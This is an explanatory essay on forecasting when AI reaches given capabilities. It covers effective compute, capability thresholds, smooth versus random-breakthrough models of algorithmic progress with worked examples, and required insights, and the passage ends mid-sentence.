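# Forecasting AI with scaled compute and random algorithmic breakthroughs

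## Compute, algorithms and forecasts of AI progress

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as doing a professional's work. Most track two inputs, computing power and algorithms. Since about 2010, developers have greatly increased the computing power they use for training, and researchers have found better training methods that get more out of each computation. Forecasters usually project both inputs as smooth curves. Some models keep the smooth curve for computing power but treat algorithmic progress as a series of breakthroughs that arrive at random times, each of which multiplies what the computing power can do by a random amount. The parts of this kind of model come from forecasting reports, forum posts, growth economics and experiments that measure how much particular algorithms help, rather than from a single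 paper.

### Effective compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

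More compute makes it possible to train a larger network, which can represent more complicated patterns, on more examples. The gains are surprisingly regular. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses "scaling laws", simple formulas that predict a network's performance from the compute and other resources used to train it. These formulas most directly predict error on the training task, such as guessing the next word of a text, and the link between that error and useful work is looser. Still, history also suggests that more compute helps. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods that succeeded in the past decade had already existed for decades, but became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them properly.

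Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers measure their progress in compute. They count the operations needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance with an old method and with a newer one, then divide the old count by the new one. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the best network they tested could be trained to match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. On that task, algorithmic efficiency (A) therefore rose from 1 in 2012 to 44 in 2019.

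Effective compute (E) combines the two inputs in one number:

E = A × C

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in the reference year, when A is 1 by definition. Some years later it trains another with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its algorithms now need half as many operations for a given result, so A is 2. Effective compute is then 2 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁶. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old algorithms on ten times the original compute. Forecasters mostly work with logarithms, because the logarithms of the two inputs add. The lab gained about 0.7 orders of magnitude from compute and 0.3 from algorithms, for a total of one.

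Epoch AI's *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how an improvement's value can change with scale. A technique that halves the compute needed to train a small model might help a large one far more or not at all. The algorithmic term, A, also includes gains that are hardly algorithmic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the gain comes from better training data.

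### From a threshold to a date

A timeline model turns effective compute into dates. The forecaster first chooses an ability and estimates the effective compute, T, that a system would need to have it. This is the capability threshold. The forecaster then projects E into the future and looks for the year in which it passes T. Since nobody knows T, the forecaster gives it a probability distribution, and the answer comes out as a distribution too:

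P(the ability exists by year t) = P(T ≤ E(t))

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 10²⁶ today and grows by one order of magnitude a year. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that T is below 10²⁸ and a 50% chance that it is below 10³¹ must then think there is a 10% chance that the ability arrives within two years and a 50% chance that it arrives within five. Each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the threshold corresponds to one year of uncertainty about the date, or two years if E grows by only half an order of magnitude a year.

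The threshold is usually the most uncertain number in the calculation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate it. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that would make economic growth about ten times faster. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. Her median estimate was around 10²⁸ operations if training takes about as much computation as one brain performs while growing up, and around 10⁴¹ if it takes as much as all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She put most weight on estimates for networks that run on roughly as much computation as a brain, with medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021),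 an interview with Daniel Filan, she said that her distribution for the threshold spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

Later modellers replaced the single threshold with a gradual climb. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at T. Thomas Kwa prefers an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. All of these curves translate effective compute into ability, so each still needs a forecast of A.

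### Algorithms as a smooth trend

Cotra's forecast of A was the simplest. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological anchor, until it had fallen by between two and five orders of magnitude. Lowering the requirement as algorithms improve is the same calculation as holding T fixed and raising A. Her main evidence was the AlexNet study, which implied a halving every 16 months, but she chose a more cautious pace. With her assumptions about hardware and spending, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median of 2052, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, calls a date around the 2050s no longer plausible and puts the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE* estimate that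 the compute requirement halves every 9 to 16 months, much faster than Cotra assumed.

Cotra distinguished the steady progress that comes from refining architectures and learning methods from "breakthrough" progress, which takes the training of a transformative model from astronomically hard, or impossible, to broadly feasible. Her projections give steady progress a yearly rate and a limit, but they give breakthroughs no frequency or size and include them mainly through judgement. She reserved 10% of her probability for the case in which every biological anchor badly underestimates the compute required, which is roughly the case in which scaling up the ideas of 2020 would not be enough. According to Epoch AI, she also argued that the model gives too little probability to transformative AI at late dates, because the field will probably have found another path to it by then.

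According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether and expected AI sooner. The dispute was partly about whether algorithms improve gradually or through paradigm shifts whose timing nobody can predict.

Davidson kept Cotra's overall structure but dropped her fixed rate. He took a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which progress depends on how much research people pay for and each further gain tends to get harder. He expected spending to rise as human-level AI came near, so in his model A speeds up. It still has no jumps in it. (Smooth need not mean slow: even with continuous progress, Davidson put about 15% on AI going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year.)

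Epoch AI wrote out the same idea as an equation in *GATE*. With R for research effort, which there means spending on software research, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^q

The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, and q sets how strongly progress responds to effort. A positive φ means that each gain makes the next one harder to find, while a negative φ means that earlier discoveries help with later ones. Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by a factor that shrinks to zero as A approaches an assumed ceiling. Far below that ceiling, if φ is positive and research effort grows at a constant rate g, A settles into steady growth at the rate q × g / φ, which is a fixed trend like Cotra's.

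The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is much more complex, with 33 parameters by METR's count. Labour and compute for experiments combine to produce research, which raises algorithmic efficiency, and the model accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Its makers estimate the pace of that progress from time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Progress can accelerate sharply, partly because AI takes over some of the research, but A still follows a continuous path.

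Kwa thought the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to how one extrapolates time horizons, so he built a version with eight parameters. In the notation used here, his equation for algorithms is:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is human research labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate that falls as A^(−β), the same form as in *GATE*. Kwa assumes that A was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and lets β range from 0.3 to 1. β is one of the two parameters that affect his forecast dates most.

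Nearly all the randomness in these forecasts reflects uncertainty about constants. To produce a range of dates, Kwa draws a value for each parameter, runs the equations, and repeats. Every run follows a smooth path, and the paths differ because the constants differ. With the true constants, his model would give one exact date. The equations do not include breakthroughs, but his note lists an absence of architectural breakthroughs as one example of what progress "hitting a wall" would look like. The smooth curve seems to assume that breakthroughs will continue.

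### Progress as random events

One older forecast, the insight-based model in Epoch AI's review, counts discoveries. It starts with a guess about what fraction of the insights needed for AI have already been found. It then fits a straight line to the number of major discoveries since 1945 and extends it until the remaining insights have been found. The model treats discoveries as separate events, but it assumes they come at an even pace and counts them all equally, so its forecast is another smooth trend, measured in discoveries.

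The alternative is to let algorithmic breakthroughs arrive at unpredictable times, each raising A by an unpredictable factor. Compute grows steadily, as before, and A stays constant between breakthroughs.

Suppose A rises a hundredfold over four years. It could grow smoothly by about 3.2-fold a year, or it could grow through three minor advances worth a factor of 1.5 each and a single thirtyfold breakthrough in the third year. In the second case, a forecaster who measured the trend after two years would have found almost no progress and predicted advanced AI far too late, while one who measured it just after the breakthrough would have predicted it too early. Even a forecaster who knew the exact threshold and the average rate of discovery couldn't pin down the date, because the next big advance might come next month or in five years, and it could raise effective compute from well below the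 threshold to well above it.

Models that assume smooth algorithmic progress lose little accuracy if that progress is the sum of hundreds of small, independent improvements, because the luck averages out. But if a few large advances make up most of the total, progress over almost any stretch of years will be well above or below the average. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

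## The basic model: steady compute growth plus random speed-ups

The breakthrough model fits in one equation:

log E(t) = log E(0) + g × t + (log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log S_N(t))

The logarithms are to base 10, so one unit is one order of magnitude. E(0) is effective compute today, and E(t) is effective compute t years from now. Growth in training compute adds a constant g orders of magnitude each year. N(t) is the number of breakthroughs in the first t years, and S₁, S₂ and so on are their speed-ups, the factors by which they multiply algorithmic efficiency. A speed-up of 2 adds about 0.3 to log E, and a speed-up of 10 adds 1.

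Both the number of breakthroughs and their sizes are random. The model assumes that breakthroughs follow a Poisson process with arrival rate λ, so the chance of one in any very short interval dt is λ × dt, regardless of when earlier ones arrived. On average, λ × t breakthroughs arrive in t years, and the chance that none arrives is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.5 a year, the average gap is two years, but there is a 37% chance of no breakthrough in two years and a 14% chance of none in four. The size of each speed-up is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution.

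Mathematicians call the sum in brackets a compound Poisson process, "compound" because each arrival brings a random amount. Insurers use such processes to model claims, and engineers use them to model wear. In *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (2024), for example, random shocks damage machine parts by random amounts. *A State-Dependent Dual Risk Model* (2015) is closer to the AI case. It models a venture capital firm that pays for research continuously and earns profits at random moments. The steady spending reduces its wealth, so the question is whether the firm goes bankrupt. In the AI model both terms can only raise E, and we want to know when it passes the capability threshold T.

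### Average growth and spread

The average growth rate follows from looking at one short interval dt. With probability λ × dt a breakthrough arrives and adds log S. Otherwise algorithms add nothing. The expected gain from algorithms is therefore λ × dt × mean(log S). Adding up all the intervals in a year, and including compute, gives the mean growth rate μ:

μ = g + λ × mean(log S)

The variance takes one more step. The expected square of the gain in the interval is λ × dt × mean((log S)²). Variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected gain, but that second quantity is proportional to dt² and vanishes as the interval shrinks. What happens in one interval doesn't affect any other, so their variances add. Compute grows predictably in this model and contributes nothing. The variance per year, v, is

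v = λ × mean((log S)²)

The formula uses the mean of (log S)² rather than the variance of log S because both the number and the size of breakthroughs are random. Randomness in their number contributes λ × (mean(log S))², and randomness in their size contributes λ × variance(log S). If breakthroughs arrived on a fixed schedule, only the second term would remain.

After t years the expected gain is μ × t, and its standard deviation is √(v × t). The expected gain grows faster than the standard deviation, so luck matters less relative to the expected gain over longer periods.

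### A worked example

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, so g is 0.6. This is close to the 3.6-fold growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports for recent years. Suppose also that breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year and that log S follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. Small advances are then the most common, and larger ones are steadily less likely. The median speed-up is about 2.2, about 13.5% of breakthroughs exceed a factor of 10, and about 2% exceed a factor of 100. These sizes are illustrative, and measured ones may differ.

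Breakthroughs then add an average of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.8. The same essay puts actual algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who thinks that small refinements account for the difference can add 0.23 to g as a second smooth term. The example omits this term to keep the arithmetic simple.

It matters that the model averages log S rather than S, because with these numbers the average of S is infinite. Enormous speed-ups are rare, but not rare enough to keep the average finite. This happens whenever the mean of log S is above about 0.43. The average of E(t) is also infinite, so it would be useless to forecast, but the average of log E(t), the median of E(t) and the date of crossing a threshold are all finite.

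The mean growth rate μ is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 orders of magnitude a year. The mean square of an exponential variable is twice the square of its mean, so v is 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the threshold is 5 orders of magnitude away, compute growth alone would reach it in 5 / 0.6 = 8.3 years. Breakthroughs can only shorten this time, so 8.3 years is the longest it could take. Steady growth at the mean rate of 0.85 orders of magnitude a year would take 5.9 years.

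The expected wait with random breakthroughs is slightly longer than the smooth one, because a breakthrough can carry E past the threshold and the excess does nothing to bring the date forward. Breakthroughs supply 0.25 of every 0.85 orders of magnitude gained, or 29%, so there is a 29% chance that a jump crosses the threshold rather than steady compute growth. An exponential distribution has no memory: given that a jump reaches the threshold, the distance it goes beyond has the same distribution as a whole jump, with a mean of 0.5. *First passage times over stochastic boundaries for subdiffusive processes* (2019) notes this property for a wider class of processes with exponential jumps. The average excess is therefore 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.15 orders of magnitude. Average growth multiplied by the expected wait must equal the distance plus the average excess, an identity that probabilists know as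 Wald's equation. The expected wait is

(5 + 0.15) / 0.85 = 6.1 years

The spread in the date comes from the spread in E. After 5.9 years the standard deviation of log E is √(0.25 × 5.9) = 1.2 orders of magnitude, and at 0.85 orders of magnitude a year that is worth about 1.4 years. In general, with D for the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude:

standard deviation of the date ≈ √(D × v / μ³)

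The distribution of the date also approaches a bell curve as the threshold gets more distant. Roynette, Vallois and Volpi proved this in *Lévy processes* for similar processes that fluctuate continuously as well as jump. A threshold five orders of magnitude away is not very distant when a typical jump is half an order of magnitude, and an exact calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.3 years.

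The curve is also lopsided. It ends abruptly at 8.3 years, the crossing time if no breakthrough arrives, which has a 1.6% chance of happening. It trails off gradually on the early side, with about an 8% chance of crossing within four years and about a 2% chance within three.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, the economist Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy when it arrives in fewer, larger packages than usual. A less lumpy version of the example has ten times as many breakthroughs, 5 a year, each a tenth the size in orders of magnitude. Mean growth stays at 0.85 a year, but the variance falls to a tenth of its earlier value, because v is proportional to λ and to the square of the breakthroughs' size.

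| Breakthroughs | Expected wait (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Middle 80% of outcomes (years) | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year, mean log size 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 to 7.7 | 8% |
| 5 a year, mean log size 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.45 | 5.3 to 6.5 | under 0.01% |
| Smooth trend of 0.25 a year | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 | 0% |

Lumpy breakthroughs roughly triple the spread of arrival dates but move the expected date by only about two months. A smooth curve is therefore enough for a forecaster who only wants a central date. It would mislead someone who has to prepare for an early arrival, because large breakthroughs give an 8% chance of crossing within four years, which nearly disappears when the breakthroughs are small.

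### Unknown rates and thresholds

So far the example has treated g, λ, the size distribution and the threshold as known. None of them is, and errors in a rate behave differently from luck in the timing of breakthroughs. A lucky year and an unlucky year tend to cancel out. If λ is lower than the forecaster believed, every year disappoints. When λ itself is uncertain, the variance of the gain from algorithms after t years becomes

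t × mean(λ) × mean((log S)²) + t² × variance(λ) × (mean(log S))²

The first term reflects chance and grows with t. The second reflects uncertainty about the rate and grows with t², so it eventually exceeds the first, however small it is initially. It is also hard to reduce by counting past breakthroughs. For example, three breakthroughs in six years give an estimated rate of 0.5 a year, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.5.

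Cotra's forecast shows how much a wrong growth rate can shift a predicted date. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the measured factor was 3.0. Together with smaller errors elsewhere, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The essay estimates that her model required about twelve orders of magnitude of growth, which takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. *Takeoff speeds update* found that new evidence moved the date of full economic automation in Davidson's model from around 2040 to 2030, partly because compute and algorithms were scaling much faster than he had assumed.

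Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for key rates instead of distributions. The complaint seems right, but a distribution only helps if it is wide enough, and one centred on 1.3 that stopped at 2 would still have been too narrow.

Critics disagree about whether the growth rate was the main problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies, in effect, that the choice of biological anchor hardly mattered, because dropping all of them except a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes her estimates. One wrong date can't settle this, since halving the distance to the threshold has the same effect in the model as doubling the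 growth rate. But the error in the growth rate has been measured, and it is large enough to account for about ten years. The threshold can't be measured in a comparable way until a system crosses it.

Estimates of the threshold vary widely. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson thought the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all was most likely around 10,000-fold, but his distribution ran from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude. At 0.85 orders of magnitude a year, the largest gap would take over nine years longer to cross than the smallest.

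Epoch AI tried to derive a threshold from scaling laws in an interactive forecast from 2023. As a language model improves, a judge needs to read more of its text to tell it apart from an expert's. Epoch AI asked how much training compute would make the judge need about as much text as a scientific paper contains. The answer depends on how much text counts as enough, and an internal poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also depends on how much slower human judges are than an ideal judge. The median guess for this slowdown was a factor of 53, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290. Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter of all.

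*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the makers of the AI Futures Model, covers a nearer milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update estimates the effective compute this requires by extrapolating three different trends: the length of tasks that AI can do, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. The makers prefer the third method. In a simplified version, one forecaster puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, and thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Each forecaster then weights the three methods, so the forecast combines several rough guesses,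 though these may well contain the same mistakes.

### Simulating the model

Formulas become unwieldy once several inputs are uncertain, so forecasters simulate. One run of the breakthrough model goes like this:

1. Draw a threshold T, a growth rate g, an arrival rate λ and a mean breakthrough size from the distributions that express the forecaster's uncertainty. If several methods for setting the threshold compete, first pick one at random, with probabilities equal to their weights.
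2. Draw the waiting time to the next breakthrough from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ.
3. Raise log E by g times the waiting time. If that takes E past T, work out when it got there, record the date and stop.
4. Otherwise draw a speed-up S and add log S. If E is now past T, record the date of the breakthrough and stop. If it isn't, go back to step 2.

The computer repeats the run thousands of times with new random draws. The forecast probability of crossing the threshold by a given year is the share of runs that have crossed it by then. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, far smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs.

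In a single run with the example's original values, the first breakthrough might come after 1.7 years, when compute growth has added 1.02 orders of magnitude. It is a twofold speed-up, which brings the total to 1.32. Compute growth raises the total to 2.82 over the next 2.5 years, and a sixteenfold breakthrough then takes it to 4.02. The next breakthrough is more than three years away, but compute growth adds the last 0.98 in 1.6 years, so the run ends after 5.8 years. Another run, with different waits and speed-ups, might end after 4 or 8 years.

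Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7 orders of magnitude away, and λ is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 a year, with everything else as before. The expected wait is 5.9 years, almost unchanged, but the standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 2.5 years. The unknown threshold contributes 58% of the variance, the unknown rate 16%, and the random timing and size of breakthroughs only 26%. Splitting the breakthroughs into ten times as many small ones therefore reduces the standard deviation only to 2.2 years. Cotra allowed for a range of 22 orders of magnitude, much wider than the 4 used here.

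Epoch AI's 2023 forecast works in nearly the same way, but with smooth algorithmic progress. In place of steps 2 to 4, each run draws one yearly rate of algorithmic improvement and keeps it. This rate is drawn from a normal distribution around 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, based on image recognition, then multiplied by a random factor with a median of about two thirds, because progress towards transformative AI may run at a different pace. Each run also draws a ceiling on algorithmic gains, with a median of about 5 orders of magnitude, and a limit on the share of world output that anyone will spend on training. Growth slows near these limits.

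With its default settings, the forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2025, a 50% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance only by 2084. The 55-year gap between the last two dates comes at least partly from the ceilings, which can hold a run below its threshold for decades. Compute in the worked example grows forever without a ceiling, so its upper limit of 8.3 years is much firmer than any real forecast could justify.

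Epoch AI also reduced the probability of thresholds at or below around 10²⁵ operations, because the largest training runs of 2023 had used about that much compute without producing transformative AI. Every simulation of this type needs a similar correction. In the breakthrough model, the simplest way to make it is to discard any simulated run whose threshold lies below today's effective compute. As E rises without transformative AI appearing, more low thresholds are ruled out and the remaining ones become more probable.

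A simulation's probabilities don't account for the possibility that its structure is wrong. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Such adjustments are guesswork, but leaving the figures alone would mean assuming that the model has no important mistakes.

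### Testing the assumptions

The model also assumes that compute grows steadily, and a slowdown would delay distant thresholds more than near ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from constant growth in both research compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete, then estimates the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. The delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher standards of reliability. In the breakthrough model, a slowdown after three years doesn't affect a threshold that E would reach before then. But if compute growth in the worked example halves at that point, from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the expected wait rises from 6.1 years to nearly 8, and the latest possible date moves from 8.3 years to 13.7.

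The Palm–Khintchine theorem provides a decent argument for Poisson arrivals. If many separate groups each make breakthroughs rarely and independently, their combined discoveries come close to a Poisson process even if no single group's do. AI researchers aren't independent, though, because they read the same papers and one discovery often makes the next one possible. If breakthroughs in the worked example always came in pairs, and the pairs arrived half as often as single breakthroughs did, average growth would stay the same. But the variance per year would rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which would widen the spread of dates by about a fifth. One breakthrough exactly every two years would instead halve the original variance. Clustering seems more likely than regular spacing, since a new method usually leads to a round of improvements.

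The sizes of the speed-ups may also depend on one another. If researchers find the largest gains first, later speed-ups will be smaller, and a forecast that draws them all from the same distribution will give dates that are too early.

A constant λ is convenient but hardly realistic, because the rate of breakthroughs probably varies with research effort, and the field's workforce and computing budget keep growing. If the path of λ is known, the expected number of breakthroughs is the sum of the yearly rates instead of λ × t, and the chance of a breakthrough in the simulation changes from year to year. If the path is unknown, the simulation can also draw it at random in each run.

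The model's most questionable assumption may be that speed-ups multiply in full. Two methods that each halve the compute needed will together cut it to a quarter if they remove different kinds of waste, but the second adds nothing if both remove the same waste. This overlap is most likely to be missed when the speed-up sizes come from experiments that test each method alone. If overlap takes away 30% of each log speed-up in the worked example, average growth falls from 0.85 to about 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and the smooth forecast moves from 5.9 to 6.5 years. Some methods might instead produce a larger speed-up together than the product of their separate speed-ups. Fitting λ and the sizes to total progress in past years accounts for both effects, at least for the past.

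Fixed speed-ups are also an approximation. The most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*. A discovery also doesn't improve the best AI system immediately, because a lab first has to train a model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that adding this step to the AI Futures Model made very fast progress less likely. The model's developers also question the left-hand side of the equation, calling the idea that a single number for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught". They now display a score based on test results by default, although the model still uses effective compute internally.

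## Breakthroughs that save compute and breakthroughs that are required

A speed-up reduces the compute that a system needs, so a lab without it can get the same result by buying more compute. If a rival's method is ten times as efficient, the lab needs ten times the compute. Some AI researchers use "breakthrough" to mean a required insight, an idea without which no feasible amount of compute will produce, say, an AI that can do original science. They think current methods lack such an idea.

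The two call for different mathematics. In the compound Poisson model, every speed-up raises effective compute and can bring the date forward. A required insight leaves effective compute unchanged and adds a second condition:

arrival date = the later of t_C and t_k

Here t_C is the time when effective compute passes the capability threshold, and t_k is the time when researchers find the last of the k missing insights.

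### The wait for the last insight

Suppose researchers find required insights one after another, at random times, at an average rate of ν a year. The wait for each is exponential with mean 1/ν. The total wait for k of them follows a gamma distribution, with mean k/ν and standard deviation √k/ν. The chance that at least one is still missing after t years is

P(t_k > t) = e^(−νt) × (1 + νt + (νt)²/2 + … + (νt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

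The terms in brackets cover the cases in which researchers have found none of the insights, one of them, and so on up to k − 1.

Take a case in which compute will suffice in 4 years, one insight is missing and ν is 0.25 a year. There is a 37% chance that the insight is still missing at year 4. If it is, the expected further wait is another 4 years, because an exponential wait has no memory, so the system arrives at year 8 on average. Otherwise it arrives at year 4. The expected date is

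0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 8 = 5.5 years

Compute and the insight each take 4 years on average, yet having both takes 5.5. An early insight saves no time if the compute isn't there, while a late one causes a delay. More missing insights make the date later and much less certain:

| Insights missing | Chance of still lacking one at year 4 | Expected date (years) | 90% chance of arrival by (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
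| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 74% | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 12.1 | 21.3 |

Speed-ups also save less time when insights are missing. A speed-up that makes compute sufficient at year 3 instead of year 4 saves a full year if no insight is missing. It saves about seven months on average if one insight is missing, and less than three months if two are.

The gamma distribution suits insights that build on one another. If researchers can look for two insights at the same time, each with its own rate of 0.25 a year, finding both takes an average of 6 years instead of 8. The expected date in the example then moves from 8.4 years away to 6.7.

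One forecast that Epoch AI reviewed, for whole brain emulation (simulating an entire human brain on a computer), gives separate dates to four ingredients: fast enough hardware, a project that can afford it, a detailed enough brain scan, and enough neuroscience to run the scan. Emulation becomes possible when the last ingredient arrives, and the median date for that is 2064. The forecast treats the ingredients as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. The forecast date is therefore probably somewhat too late, because the last ingredient arrives sooner, on average, when the ingredients tend to come early or late together.

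### Compute that waits for an idea

If a required insight comes late, labs keep buying computers in the meantime. In the example, a late insight arrives on average 4 years after compute becomes sufficient. If training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as before, it grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude during that delay. The first system to use the insight could then train on about 250 times the compute it needs. The overall chance of a surplus greater than tenfold, including cases where the insight is not late, is 24%. If compute arrives last, the first capable system has only just enough.

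The surplus may include capabilities as well as hardware. Language models already have far broader knowledge than any person and work faster. If they lack one ingredient for open-ended research, the first system to have it would probably also have these strengths and could start well above human level. Governments that monitor large data centres might get little warning, because the decisive step would be a researcher's idea rather than a construction project.

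Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this argument much further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the missing insight to lead to artificial general intelligence that needs only about one consumer gaming chip to train, which he estimates is a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. On this view, the compute condition was met years ago, and the date depends only on the insight. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2022, they now use more than 100,000 times the compute he thinks is needed. Byrnes also thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field.

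A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers will first have a weak version of the insight, perhaps one that needs a thousand times as much compute as the human brain to match top experts, and will combine it with language models. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fit this pattern. The company had a prototype in 2023, well before it released the first model, and later versions improved step by step.

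In the worked example, a first version that needed 1,000 times the compute of the finished one would use up the 250-fold surplus, and the lab would have to wait for more compute. The size of the jump therefore depends on whether the surplus exceeds the first version's inefficiency. The reply also estimates that AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compute takes two and a half to four years to grow that much. A lab with a 250-fold surplus and a mature method could cover nearly all of that range at once.

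Byrnes answers that a gradual transition needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one, but the inefficiency of early versions seems a decent candidate, at least if his estimate of one gaming chip is too low.

### Estimating the date from past insights

The insight-based forecast, which extends a count of past discoveries, comes from the Median Group, a small research group. In 2018 it published a list of major technical insights in AI, with details of who discovered each, and an interactive model based on it. According to Epoch AI, the list covers discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory, a 1997 network design for processing sequences such as sentences. If the user guesses that researchers have found a share f of the necessary insights, and the count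 has grown evenly from about zero in 1945, the number of insights on the list cancels out:

years remaining = years since 1945 × (1 − f) / f

In 2026, a guess of 90% gives 9 years, 80% gives about 20, and 50% gives 81. The history determines only the pace, so the differences between these forecasts come entirely from the guess.

A user who would rather not guess the total number of insights needed can give it a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. The version that Epoch AI reviewed gave an 8% chance of advanced AI by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100 and a median after the year 3000. If insights have arrived at an even pace since 1945, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.25 gives nearly the same figures. This distribution implies an 84% chance that researchers have found less than half of the necessary insights and a 56% chance that they have found less than a tenth, which is the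 main reason the dates are so late.

Choosing what to count is also difficult. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind almost all modern language models, could count as one insight or several, because its central mechanism, self-attention, came from earlier papers. The 2017 paper showed that a model could use self-attention without the older components around it. Giving every insight equal weight also makes a useful network design count as much as deep learning itself. Epoch AI notes that the constant rate is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery.

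A deeper problem is that the Median Group defines an insight as a fundamental advance that improves what AI can do without using more resources. This definition describes a speed-up, but the model treats every insight on its list as required and leaves compute out of the calculation. A history of useful discoveries can't show which of them AI could have done without. When eight of Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one 3% on average, and two of them gave it none.

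A more recent estimate uses similar reasoning and gets much earlier dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024, which lets a model work through intermediate steps. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If the last comparable discovery came a years ago, then

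P(the next one takes more than t years) = a / (a + t)

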